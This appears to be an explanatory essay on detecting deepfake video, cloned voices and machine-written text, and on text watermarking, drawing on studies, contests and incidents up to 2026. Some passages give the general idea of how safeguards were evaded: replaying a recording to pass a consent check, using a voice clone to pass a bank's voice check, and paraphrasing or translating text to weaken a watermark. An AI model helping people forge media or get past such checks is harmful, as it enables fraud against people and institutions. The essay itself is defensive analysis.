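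*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video and 1,975 images, along with audio, that users of social media and of the free checking service TrueMedia.org had flagged as suspicious during 2024. Three open-source video detectors averaged an AUC of about 93% on the test sets in their original papers, but 55% on this material. The average for three image detectors fell from 97% to 54%. (The abstract gives the relative falls as 50% for video and 45% for images, but the published table implies about 41% for video.) The best commercial products did better, with 78% accuracy on video and 82% on images. When the best image product flagged an image as fake, it was right 99% of the time, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

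Users tended to submit items they couldn't judge themselves, so the items in this collection are probably harder to judge than the average fake. Trained analysts did better on them, however. When the head of the labelling team rechecked a sample, the new labels differed from the original ones for fewer than 10% of items.

Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, call the struggle "an uneven contest". They ran ten detectors on fakes from generators published between 2021 and 2024, and the detectors' mean AUCs ranged from 50% to 72%. Human volunteers reached 93%. However, the detectors date from 2018 to 2023, so most were older than the newest fakes. The human score is also based on the average of everyone's ratings of each video. Each of the 271 volunteers watched 20 of the 320 clips, so about 17 people rated each clip, and their average should be more accurate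 than one person's rating.

Individual viewers do much worse against the newest generators. Shykula and colleagues showed volunteers silent five-second clips of people speaking in public, and the volunteers recognised 52.6% of the fakes. They mistook only 24% of the genuine clips for fakes, so they could tell the difference to some extent, and Shykula and colleagues' description of the result as barely better than chance is slightly too pessimistic. But the volunteers could not tell genuine clips from those that LTX 2.3 generated from a frame of real footage, 25.2% of which they called fake.

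The nine detectors in the same study, all published in 2025 or 2026, had AUCs between 44% and 70%, compared with 76% to 94% on a slightly older collection of fakes. Several had AUCs far below 50% on particular generators, meaning they tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real videos. But some detectors did fairly well on the LTX clips that had fooled people, with AUCs of 80% or more, so they were picking up traces that viewers can't see.

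Detectors performed similarly on news footage. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 1,830 genuine clips of wars, disasters and other public events and had nine generators continue each from its opening frame. Seven detectors averaged AUCs of 44% to 57%, depending on the generator. When set to wrongly flag 5% of genuine videos, the detectors caught 3% to 8% of the fakes on average, while flagging 5% of all videos at random would have caught 5%.

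General-purpose AI models, which many people might consult instead, were not much better. The strongest in this study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged about 63% accuracy across real and fake clips. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of the popular chatbots the Brennan Center tested could not identify AI-generated media, even when they had created it.

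### How quickly a detector ages

These studies test old detectors on new fakes, but many things besides age change at the same time. Richings and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of age with DeepSpeak, a collection of webcam videos of consenting people and deepfakes made from them. Its creators released version 1.0 in August 2024 and generated version 2.0 in April 2025. Each version has over ten thousand videos of about 200 people. The team trained one detector on version 1.1 and another on version 2.0, then tested each detector on both versions.

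| Detector trained on | Tested on | Fakes caught | Genuine videos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.1 | Version 1.1 | 98.7% | 2.7% |
| Version 2.0 | Version 2.0 | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | 64.2% | 4.2% |
| Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | 97.8% | 24.2% |

Each detector is nearly perfect on its own collection, but the older detector misses more than a third of the newer fakes. Its AUC falls less, from 99.7% to 90.2%, so it still tends to rank fakes above genuine videos. Lowering the threshold for flagging a video would therefore catch some of the missed fakes, but it would also cause more false alarms.

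False alarms matter a great deal because most videos are genuine. Suppose a website runs the older detector on 990,000 genuine videos and 10,000 fakes. If the fakes are of the detector's own period, it catches 9,874 of them but also flags 26,334 genuine videos (2.66%), so only 27% of the videos it flags are fake. If the fakes are of the newer kind, it catches 6,419 and flags 41,976 genuine videos, so only 13% of the videos it flags are fake. It also misses 3,581 fakes, compared with 126 from its own period.

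Even the newer detector is wrong in almost three flags out of four, so much of the difficulty is unrelated to a detector's age. This is hard to see from the study's tables, which show that 98.7% of the older detector's flags were correct on the newer videos. That figure is inflated by the high proportion of fakes in the test, which the published accuracy and recall imply was about five in six.

The study probably overstates how much detectors worsen because of time alone. The abstract gives a gap of six months, but the two collections are dated eight months apart. They also contain different people and different generating software. About half the fakes in version 2.0 are avatars, which version 1.1 lacks, so the older detector was tested on an unfamiliar type of fake as well as newer examples of familiar types. Some of the software in version 2.0 is also older than some in version 1.1. Version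 2.0 includes SimSwap, a face-swapping method from 2020, while version 1.1 includes a lip-syncing tool from 2022.

The reverse test supports the same conclusion. The newer detector caught almost all the older fakes but wrongly flagged 24% of the genuine videos in the older collection. Progress in generators can't explain these false alarms, since genuine webcam footage isn't made with generators. Differences in the people, cameras or rooms are more likely causes. If 1% of the videos on a website were fake, only about 4% of those flagged by a detector with these error rates would be fake.

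The loss of recall in the forward direction is still hard to dismiss, because the older detector's false alarms rose only a little on the new people and nearly all of the decline came from missed fakes. A website faces the same problem whether the cause is newer software or just different software, because forgers can choose either.

### Can retraining keep up?

Much of the failure comes from outdated training data. All nine detectors in the study by Shykula and colleagues were trained on FaceForensics++, so even methods published in 2025 and 2026 were trained on face swaps from 2019. When the team retrained the best detector on clips from one recent generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, its AUC rose to at least 93% on three commercial generators that were not in its training data. But its AUC on Kling 3.0 stayed at about 70%, and retraining on LTX 2.3 instead lowered the average across generators.

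Other results suggest that data matters more than clever design. Chandra and colleagues retrained open-source detectors on part of their 2024 collection, and the best video detector came within three percentage points of the top commercial product. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that simple open-source methods can nearly match commercial products on the images from that collection.

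Some researchers report much better results against unfamiliar generators. *EA-Swin* (2026) describes a detector trained on recent video generators that was 97% accurate on generators it had not been trained on. *ExposeAnyone* (2026) models how a particular person's face moves during speech, so it depends less on the quirks of any one generator. It reached an AUC of 94% on fakes from OpenAI's Sora 2, on which earlier detectors failed. The method seems best suited to public figures, for whom genuine footage is plentiful.

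*Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) found that higher video quality did not reliably make AI-generated videos harder to detect. It trained three detectors on one generator at a time and tested them on videos from the others.

A detector's high score in one test may not carry over to another. ForgeLens was 98% accurate in the *EA-Swin* tests, on generators that its training had presumably covered, but had AUCs of only 48% to 70% in the tests by Liang and colleagues. Training data may explain most of the gap, and accidental clues may explain some of it. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that differences in compression and resolution between real and fake pictures distorted the results of one large image benchmark. Liang and colleagues and Shykula and colleagues reduced this risk by encoding all their videos in the same way, and the detectors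 scored low in both groups' tests.

Websites also damage the evidence that detectors rely on. Liang and colleagues simulated the effects of sharing videos on social media. A group of AI models that other researchers had trained specifically to detect fakes caught 46% of them before the simulated sharing and 1.4% after.

Retraining can restore performance against a known generator, but someone first has to collect enough of its output. Richings and colleagues found that the best results required new fakes of at least 100 different people. With only a few dozen, it was better to start from an old detector and adjust it. If the generator has open weights, researchers can make the examples themselves within days. If criminals are using private software, the defenders must wait for its products to turn up. (Whether learnable traces will always exist is a separate, theoretical question.)

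### The four dates

For face swaps and similar deepfakes, the dates are:

| Date | Event | When |
|---|---|---|
| Offence demonstrated (O₁) | Face2Face transfers expressions in live video | 2016 |
| Offence in public hands (O₂) | FakeApp becomes available | January 2018 |
| Defence demonstrated (D₁) | The blinking detector | June 2018 |
| Defence in ordinary use (D₂) | Facebook has a deepfake detector in operation | By June 2020 |

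Research on detection lagged research on generation by about two years. This estimate excludes the image forensics programs of the early 2000s, which looked for signs of editing by hand and gave little protection against fakes made by neural networks. Counting those programs would put the defence about 13 years ahead.

The deployment lag is at most two years and five months. This is much shorter than the lag for signed photographs, because one company can run a detector on its own website without waiting for camera makers or anyone else. The deployment date used here favours the defence, since it shows only that a detector was running. The public could use TrueMedia.org from September 2024, five months after journalists could, but people had to seek it out.

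Detection research falls behind again each time a new type of generator appears. OpenAI released Sora 2 at the end of September 2025, and the detection paper *ExposeAnyone* appeared in January 2026, a research lag of about three months. The websites where people watch videos still have to adopt laboratory results like this one.

Detectors probably catch a smaller share of fakes than they did in 2024. A website that scanned everything in 2024 with the best commercial video detector that Chandra and colleagues tested would have caught about 77% of fakes like those in their collection. With the detectors that Liang and colleagues tested on the generators of 2026, it would have caught fewer than 10%.

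## Voice cloning and the detectors built before it

Researchers began organised work on detecting artificial speech before cloned voices were any good. In 2015 an academic group held the first ASVspoof challenge, a contest to detect speech that a computer had generated or altered to mimic a particular person. In September 2016 DeepMind published WaveNet, a neural network that made synthetic speech sound far more natural. Cheap cloning reached the general public in January 2023, when the start-up ElevenLabs opened its website, so the defenders had a head start of more than seven years.

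However, they were trying to protect machines. Automatic speaker verification lets a customer use their voice as a password. The customer records a few sentences, which a computer reduces to a numerical summary. When someone later phones claiming to be that customer, the computer compares the two voices and accepts the caller if the voices are similar enough. *STC Anti-spoofing Systems for the ASVspoof 2015 Challenge* (2015) gives internet banking and call centres as typical uses.

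### How an anti-spoofing system works

A speaker-verification program estimates whose voice it has received, but not whether a living person is speaking. An anti-spoofing system adds the second check. Like a video detector, it learns from labelled examples, and it then works in three steps:

1. For each new recording, it measures properties such as how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies from moment to moment.
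2. It combines the measurements into a score, with higher scores for speech that seems genuine.
3. The bank chooses a threshold θ and rejects any call that scores θ or less, even if the voice matches the customer's.

The usual measure of a detector's performance is the equal error rate. *ASVspoof 2015* (Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2015) defines it using two error rates that depend on the system's decision threshold, θ. P_miss(θ) is the share of genuine recordings that the system rejects, and P_fa(θ) is the share of fakes that it accepts. Raising θ increases P_miss and reduces P_fa, and the equal error rate is the value at which the two are equal. A system with an equal error rate of 2% can be set to reject 20 of 1,000 genuine callers and accept 20 of 1,000 clones, while random guessing has an equal error rate of 50%.

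The equal error rate can also measure speaker verification, with impostors in place of fakes. Wu and colleagues used it to show why banks needed the extra check. Their verification program had an equal error rate of 0.42% against ordinary human impostors, but against ten kinds of artificial speech its rates ranged from 0.87% to 45.79% and averaged 29.3%.

Better speaker verification did not remove the problem. *To what extent can ASV systems naturally defend against spoofing attacks?* (2024) compares eight verification systems on 29 attacks from the 2015 and 2019 contests. Attacks that used neural networks were consistently harder to resist than the others.

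### Known and unknown attacks

The 2015 contest used recordings of 106 people and ten programs for imitating them. The contestants received examples from five of the programs, and the organisers kept the other five for the final test. Sixteen teams entered. One team had the lowest equal error rate on the known programs, 0.003%, but its rate on the unknown ones was 5.231%. Another team had the lowest rate on the unknown programs, 2.013%. The first team's detector had probably learned quirks of the particular programs, as the video detectors did later.

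Much of the detectors' error came from one unknown attack, the free program MaryTTS. The other nine programs used a vocoder, which builds a sound wave from a numerical description of speech and leaves traces in the result. MaryTTS used none, and some detectors had error rates of nearly 50% on its output. It also raised the verification program's error rate to 45.79%. Wu and colleagues warned that the average across attacks could mislead, because fraudsters would probably concentrate on whichever attack worked best. In a review that November, Wu and colleagues called the problem "very much far from being solved".

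Later rounds changed the test each time:

| Round | What the test added | Best equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Ten programs for imitating voices | 0.003% on known attacks, 2.013% on unknown |
| 2017 | Genuine recordings played back through a loudspeaker | 6.73% |
| 2019 | Neural networks | 0.22% on artificial speech |
| 2021 | Compressed deepfakes, as on social media | 15.64% on that track |
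| 2024 | Everyday recordings, and fakes tuned to fool detectors | 8.61% with the supplied data, 2.59% with outside data |

The figures do not form a trend because the tests differ so much. The 2019 round attracted 63 teams, and more than half of them beat the organisers' own detectors, according to *ASVspoof 2019* (2019). But the speech in the early rounds was unusually clean. The 2024 round replaced studio recordings of about 100 people with amateur recordings of more than 4,000 people, according to *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024). The people who made the fakes could also try them on stand-in detectors and adjust their programs until the fakes passed. Two detector designs that had done well in earlier rounds had error rates of 29% and 36% in this round.

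None of the sixteen test attacks appeared in the training data, although some were variants of attacks contestants had seen during development. The best entries used large speech models that other researchers had trained on outside recordings. This reduced the lowest error rate from 8.61% to 2.59%, so training on a broad range of speech seems to help detectors catch unfamiliar fakes.

A detector with a low equal error rate can still fail in practice, because the organisers find the best threshold after seeing the answers, while a bank must set one in advance. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried a fixed threshold. They assumed that 5% of recordings were fake and that accepting a fake was ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine caller, which gives a threshold of −log(0.1 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05), or −0.64. The winning entry with outside data scored every recording above this, so a bank that used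 it unmodified at that threshold would have accepted every fake. The fix is fairly easy, since the entry ranked the recordings well and only its scale was wrong.

### Results since 2024

Commercial detectors have since done much better on the 2024 test. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) lists four with equal error rates of 0.38% to 0.79%. The new detector it describes has an error rate less than an eighteenth of the best contest entry's, or under 0.15%. By then the attacks were at least two years old, and developers could have trained on output from the same public cloning programs, so these results are weaker evidence of how well detectors handle unknown attacks than the contest results were.

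Detectors' performance still varies from one cloning program to another. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) presents a system with an overall error rate of 3.60% on the 2024 test. Its error rate is 0.48% on XTTS, a free program that can copy a voice from a short sample, and 7.74% on YourTTS, an older program of the same kind, so newer clones are evidently not always harder to detect. Telephone-style compression made less difference, with an error rate of 4.48% in the most heavily compressed condition.

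As with video, a system that does well on one dataset may not do as well on another. In *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026), a system trained on celebrity recordings had a weighted error of 0.0375 on similar recordings and 0.40 on the 2024 contest data.

### A bank's computer and a relative's telephone

This research suits banks well. A bank knows when it is checking a voice, has a recording of the real customer, controls the computer that receives the call, and may lose money if an impostor gets through. Like a website, it can install a detector on its own.

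Some banks were still vulnerable. In February 2023, weeks after ElevenLabs opened, the journalist Joseph Cox reported in Motherboard that he had used its software to pass the voice check on his own Lloyds Bank account. Seven years of contests had given banks detectors to choose from, but a bank still had to install one that worked against the newest clones.

A grandmother who gets a call in her grandson's cloned voice has none of the bank's advantages. She isn't expecting a fake, her telephone has no detector, and the caller gives her a reason to hurry. If she then phones her bank to send the money, she correctly passes both the speaker check and the anti-spoofing check, because she is the genuine customer. Neither check can detect that she was deceived on the earlier call.

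Much fraud follows this pattern. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, investment, business email, technical support, romance and government-impersonation fraud account for $15.6 billion of losses. That is about three quarters of the $20.9 billion total reported in PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*. In these frauds the victim usually sends the money, so a better check of the victim's identity would not help.

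A detector on every telephone might help. At the 0.16% false-positive rate reported in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, someone who received 2,000 genuine calls a year would get about three false alarms, which many people would accept. But that test used recordings of people reading books aloud, and real calls include crying, background noise and several speakers. A telephone company or phone maker would also have to analyse private conversations. Truecaller, a caller-identification app, introduced a voice scanner for paying American subscribers in May 2024, but the user had to suspect the call and press a button.

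### VALL-E and Voice Engine

Two large companies tried to delay offensive use of voice cloning by withholding their systems. In January 2023 Microsoft's researchers described VALL-E, which could imitate a stranger's voice from a three-second recording, but did not release it. Its successor, VALL-E 2, was "purely a research project", and Microsoft had no plans to put it in a product or give the public access. The OECD's *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns* (2024) recorded no documented harm from VALL-E 2, which is unsurprising because outsiders could not use the system.

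OpenAI had developed its own system, Voice Engine, in late 2022. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, the company used it from September 2023 to give ChatGPT a voice, and from that November to offer six preset voices to software developers. All of these came from professional actors. What OpenAI held back was the ability to copy a voice of the user's choice. (In 2019 it had released its text generator GPT-2 in stages for similar reasons.)

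OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, published on 29 March 2024, announced that Voice Engine could clone a voice from only 15 seconds of speech. OpenAI said it would preview the system but not release it widely, and urged banks to phase out voice authentication. A few partners were already testing Voice Engine under rules that required the speaker's consent. Doctors used it to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour from a video for a school project, but the delay in wider release kept this benefit from other patients.

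The delay probably gave the public little protection, because ElevenLabs was already selling voice cloning and YourTTS and XTTS were free to download. ElevenLabs opened in the same month that Microsoft described VALL-E, and more than a year before OpenAI's announcement. At most, the delay made the public wait longer for systems that could clone a voice from a shorter sample.

OpenAI used the time to introduce a stricter procedure. By October 2026 it offered cloning to "eligible customers", who must upload a recording of the speaker reading a fixed sentence of consent. OpenAI says the voice in that recording must match the voice in the sample. A forger could fake the consent recording with a competitor's cloning program, but would then have little need for OpenAI's.

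Many of OpenAI's rivals had weaker checks. In March 2025 Consumer Reports published a test of six companies' voice cloning products. Four of them, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, had no technical way to confirm that the speaker had agreed to the cloning. Users generally only had to tick a box stating that they had the right to copy the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had stronger safeguards, though the testers got around Resemble AI's by playing a recording into the microphone.

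Despite its earlier restraint, Microsoft released VibeVoice for anyone to download on 25 August 2025. The model can generate up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers. Microsoft (2025) reports that it removed the text-to-speech code on 5 September after finding that people were using the model in ways it had not intended. Anyone who had already downloaded the model could keep it.

### The New Hampshire robocall

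On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in a cloned version of President Biden's voice. It told them to save their votes for November. A political consultant, Steve Kramer, had commissioned the recording from a magician, who said that making it took less than 20 minutes and cost one dollar. (Whether such calls change elections is a separate question.)

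Detection worked once experts had the recording, but the voters who had answered the calls had no such help. Within days Pindrop, a company that sells voice security to call centres, concluded that someone had probably made the recording with ElevenLabs' software, and ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible.

On 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, responded by ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers who use them therefore generally need the recipient's consent first, though news reports described the ruling as a ban. The ruling made it easier for state officials to pursue companies that place such calls, but it didn't provide people with a way to detect them, and a fraudster who pretends to be a kidnapped grandson is already breaking more serious laws. The FCC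 later fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller's number, which was illegal regardless of the voice used. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the state's criminal charges in June 2025.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, tried to speed up the defence instead. It had announced a Voice Cloning Challenge in November 2023, and it named four winners in April 2024. Pindrop received an unpaid award for a program that checks calls in two-second pieces. Three smaller teams shared $35,000 for these ideas:

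- AI Detect uses a detector to distinguish human speech from synthetic speech.
- DeFake adds slight distortions to a recording, which people don't notice, so that cloning programs copy the voice badly.
- OriginStory uses a microphone with extra sensors to confirm that a living person is speaking, much as a signing camera vouches for a photograph.

The prizes rewarded ideas, whereas the bigger gap by then was between working detectors and ordinary telephones.

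### How much fraud uses a cloned voice?

The FBI's report for 2025 was the first to count AI-related fraud separately. It records 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, or about 4.3% of all the losses reported. AARP, which represents older Americans, notes that older adults lost $352 million of this. Cloned voices account for only part of the $893 million, and the identifiable part is small:

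| Category | Reported losses in 2025 | Share of AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud linked to AI | $632 million | 71% |
| Business email fraud involving AI | Over $30 million | 3% |
| "Distress" calls from supposed relatives | Over $5 million | 0.6% |

The FBI associates the distress calls directly with voice cloning. The business figure combines cloned voices with emails written by chatbots. If every loss in both categories had involved a cloned voice, the total would be about $35 million, or 0.17% of all reported losses. The distress calls alone account for about 0.02%.

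These figures could be too low. Victims can't report a clone they took for the real person, and the FBI acknowledged that its AI figures may be understated, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Some of the investment fraud may also have used videos in which a celebrity's cloned voice recommends a scheme. But the distress figure could overstate cloning, because scammers made this kind of call before the technology existed. A frightened grandparent can mistake a stranger's sobbing for a grandson's and later assume it was AI. We therefore can't tell from the official figures how much fraud cloned voices cause, and anyone who cites the whole $893 million as losses to voice cloning is exaggerating greatly.

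### The four dates

For cloned voices on the telephone, the dates are:

| Date | Event | When |
|---|---|---|
| Offence demonstrated (O₁) | WaveNet generates natural-sounding speech | September 2016 |
| Offence in public hands (O₂) | ElevenLabs opens its website | January 2023 |
| Defence demonstrated (D₁) | First ASVspoof results | September 2015 |
| Defence in ordinary use (D₂) | Not yet, for people answering calls | After December 2026 |

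Research on detectors came 12 months before research on voice cloning, so the research lag is minus 12 months. Voice cloning took 76 months to go from research to public use, while detectors have still not reached ordinary telephones after more than 135 months. The deployment lag is therefore 47 months so far (−12 + 135 − 76 = 47).

The defence came first only against neural voice cloning. Older programs could already fool speaker verification, so researchers met in 2013 to discuss the problem and started the contest. The date of public access is also debatable, since a free cloning program appeared on GitHub in 2019. It produced rougher results and required some technical skill, but counting it would lengthen the deployment lag to about seven and a half years.

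A bank that had a working detector by January 2023 had its defense in place no later than the offensive tools, as Bostrom recommended, so its deployment lag was zero or negative. But hardly any of the calls that families receive pass through a detector, so even the most accurate ones give families little protection.

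## GPT-2 and the detection of machine-written text

OpenAI withheld a text generator, GPT-2, before it held back Voice Engine. The company announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. GPT-2 is a language model, a neural network that estimates which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next and can write a whole passage by repeating this step. It had learned from 8 million web pages and could continue a given opening coherently for a page or more, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

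OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing, so it withheld the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and published a version about a twelfth of the size. It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped the delay would leave time to discuss the risks and, as it later added, to reduce them. This is still the clearest attempt in the history of synthetic media to prepare defences before releasing a tool that could be misused.

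### Four releases in nine months

At first OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again after six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, MIT Technology Review reported, and finished in November:

| Month in 2019 | Model released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes and a simple detector |
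| August | 774 million | A report on risks and a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the research done between the stages of GPT-2's release. Four universities and institutes studied the unreleased models under agreements with OpenAI. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and the model then produced propaganda for each ideology. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of GPT-2's texts out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model.

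By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich decided not to publish a copy after talking to researchers, while a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Other developers released larger language models between August and November. OpenAI completed its schedule anyway, to give the field a full example of a staged release.

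### Grover and the case for publishing

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (May 2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI argued that keeping generators private would leave people with little defence against them. They presented Grover, a model as large as GPT-2 that writes a news article to fit a headline. When Grover rewrote articles from propaganda websites, readers' average rating of their trustworthiness rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. Gathering the data and training the largest version cost about $35,000, which a determined propagandist could afford.

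The team then turned Grover into a detector by training it on 5,000 of its own articles and 5,000 human ones. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best existing detectors. Zellers and colleagues attribute this to how programs choose words. If a program picks words strictly according to their estimated probabilities, it occasionally picks an odd one, and the text gradually drifts away from normal English. Developers therefore usually limit the program to the most likely words, such as those whose probabilities add up to 96%.

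People don't follow that rule. If each word a person writes has a 96% chance of being in the permitted group, the chance that a 100-word passage stays entirely within it is 0.96^100, or 1.7%, whereas a machine's passage always does. To use this difference, a detector has to identify the words the generator would have excluded, and the best tool for that is a copy of the generator.

The comparison overstates Grover's lead, because its 92% accuracy came from a detector with 1.5 billion parameters, while no rival had more than 355 million. Among detectors with 355 million parameters, Grover was 79.5% accurate and one built from GPT-2 was 70.1%. When the generator was larger than the detector, Grover's accuracy fell below 81%, so a forger with a bigger model than the defender's would have an advantage.

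Solaiman and colleagues also found evidence that a generator is not necessarily its own best detector. They built a detector from RoBERTa, a language model not designed for writing passages, and it consistently beat GPT-2-based detectors of similar size. Defenders may therefore need a large amount of a generator's output more than the generator itself. OpenAI had published such output in May, six months before it released the full model.

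### What the delay achieved

Detection improved in those months. The simple detector from May counted words and pairs of words, and was 74% accurate on the full model's unrestricted output. The RoBERTa detector released in November was about 95% accurate on passages of several hundred words and about 90% at 70 words. Outside researchers produced GLTR, a program that highlights unexpected words, which raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54% to 72%.

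This fell short of the standard OpenAI had set in August, when it wrote that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. As with video, false alarms are the main problem. If 1% of a website's posts were machine-written, only 16% of the posts flagged by a 95% accurate detector would be machine-written, compared with 91% for a 99.9% accurate one. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that its detector couldn't work alone and that publishing it would help forgers evade it.

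OpenAI therefore released the full model before the defence was ready. The delay allowed time for useful research and influenced other developers, since Hugging Face, AI21 Labs and the makers of Grover all held back larger models for a time. But the delay did not give anyone a working defence, and it could not have lasted much longer unless everyone able to train such a model had cooperated.

OpenAI reported no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused, which could mean that the danger was exaggerated, that the staged release helped, or that misuse was hard to detect. The company mainly watched public forums and conceded that it might miss misuse by governments and skilled criminals. GPT-2 also needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing messages consistently, which probably protected the public more than the delayed release did.

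### The classifier of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and teachers soon had to deal with machine-written essays. On 31 January 2023 the company offered a free detector for text from many companies' models (*New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text*, 2023). On a set of difficult English texts, it caught 26% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. It was very unreliable on passages shorter than 1,000 characters and did much worse in other languages.

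With those error rates, a teacher who checked 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, would correctly flag 26 and wrongly flag 81. OpenAI withdrew the detector on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

Universities continued to use other detectors. Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many of them already used, said its AI detector had checked 65 million essays in three months, according to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023). At that scale, a 1% false-positive rate could mean accusing hundreds of thousands of honest students. Columbia Journalism Review noted that such accusations did happen, but also credited the software with deterring some cheating.

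Commercial detectors such as Pangram still look for stylistic patterns. A developer that controls the generator can instead add a signal to the text to make it detectable.

### How to count a watermark

A text watermark uses the many points at which several words would do equally well. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, describe a design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published that year. In a simple version:

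1. Before choosing a word, the program combines a secret key with the previous word and uses the result to divide its vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half.
2. It slightly raises the probability of every green word and then chooses as usual.
3. To check a text, someone with the key repeats the division at every word and counts the green words.

A person who doesn't know the key will use green words about half the time. In a human text of 200 words, the expected number is 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.1. If the program's bias produces 140, that is 5.7 standard deviations above the expected number, which would happen by chance less than once in 100 million texts. In a text of 50 words, the same 70% share of green words would occur by chance about once in 300 texts, so short messages are much harder to judge.

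Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist working with OpenAI, had proposed another approach in 2022. Language models normally use a random number to choose between words such as "overcast" and "grey". In Aaronson's approach, the program calculates that number from the key and the last few words. "Overcast" is as likely to be chosen as before, but someone with the key can recalculate the numbers and test whether the words fit them.

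Google DeepMind built SynthID-Text on this principle, and Google has used it on text from its Gemini models since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*. In a test on live Gemini traffic, users rated watermarked and ordinary answers equally. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the watermark survives cropping and mild paraphrasing, but thorough rewriting or translation can greatly weaken it. It is also weaker in factual answers, where the model has fewer words to choose from.

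### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

OpenAI had a watermark for ChatGPT and a program to detect it about a year before the Wall Street Journal revealed them in August 2024. The company was divided over whether to release them, according to The Verge's *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, and some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark.

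OpenAI gave other reasons in public. It described the method as highly accurate, even after localised changes such as paraphrasing, but easier to defeat by changing the whole text. It also feared that a watermark would disadvantage people who use ChatGPT to improve their English, TechRound reported. In an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the company said it had prioritised pictures and sound, where the risks are widely thought to be greater.

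These are reasonable concerns, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to delay watermarking. A company that watermarks its text may lose customers to rivals that don't, while much of the benefit goes to teachers and readers who aren't paying for the service. The delay contrasted with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2 to give defenders time.

### Claude's watermark and the rules of 2026

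A European requirement to mark AI output took effect on 2 August 2026 and changed the incentives. That month, Anthropic announced a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the company applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it by region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* reports that the watermark covered more than a dozen models by early December, including several older ones. On some of the older models, it may fail if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words.

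Ordinary readers still can't check for the watermark, because Anthropic offers its detector only to some businesses and to selected groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and schools. The detector also works only on Claude's text, because every company has its own key. As of August, OpenAI had signed the same European code of practice but had not publicly deployed a watermark in ChatGPT, according to the newsletter God of Prompt.

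Critics worry that the mark will be misleading. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that communications staff who use Claude to tidy up their own press releases could end up with an AI signature on them. Anthropic replies that light proofreading involves too few of Claude's own words for the watermark to work. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so someone who drafts a letter in Polish and asks Claude for an English version gets a fully watermarked letter, much as OpenAI had feared.

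Other critics expected the watermark to make the writing worse. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, answered that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, for these. Many of the social media posts and phishing messages that worried OpenAI in 2019 are shorter than that.

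*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, compares watermarks, signed metadata, logs of past output, detectors and changes to a model's structure, and finds that none meets all the legal requirements. If a watermark survives editing, a forger can insert a malicious claim into a watermarked text and let the AI company take the blame. A digital signature is harder to forge, but anyone can remove it by copying the text into a plain message.

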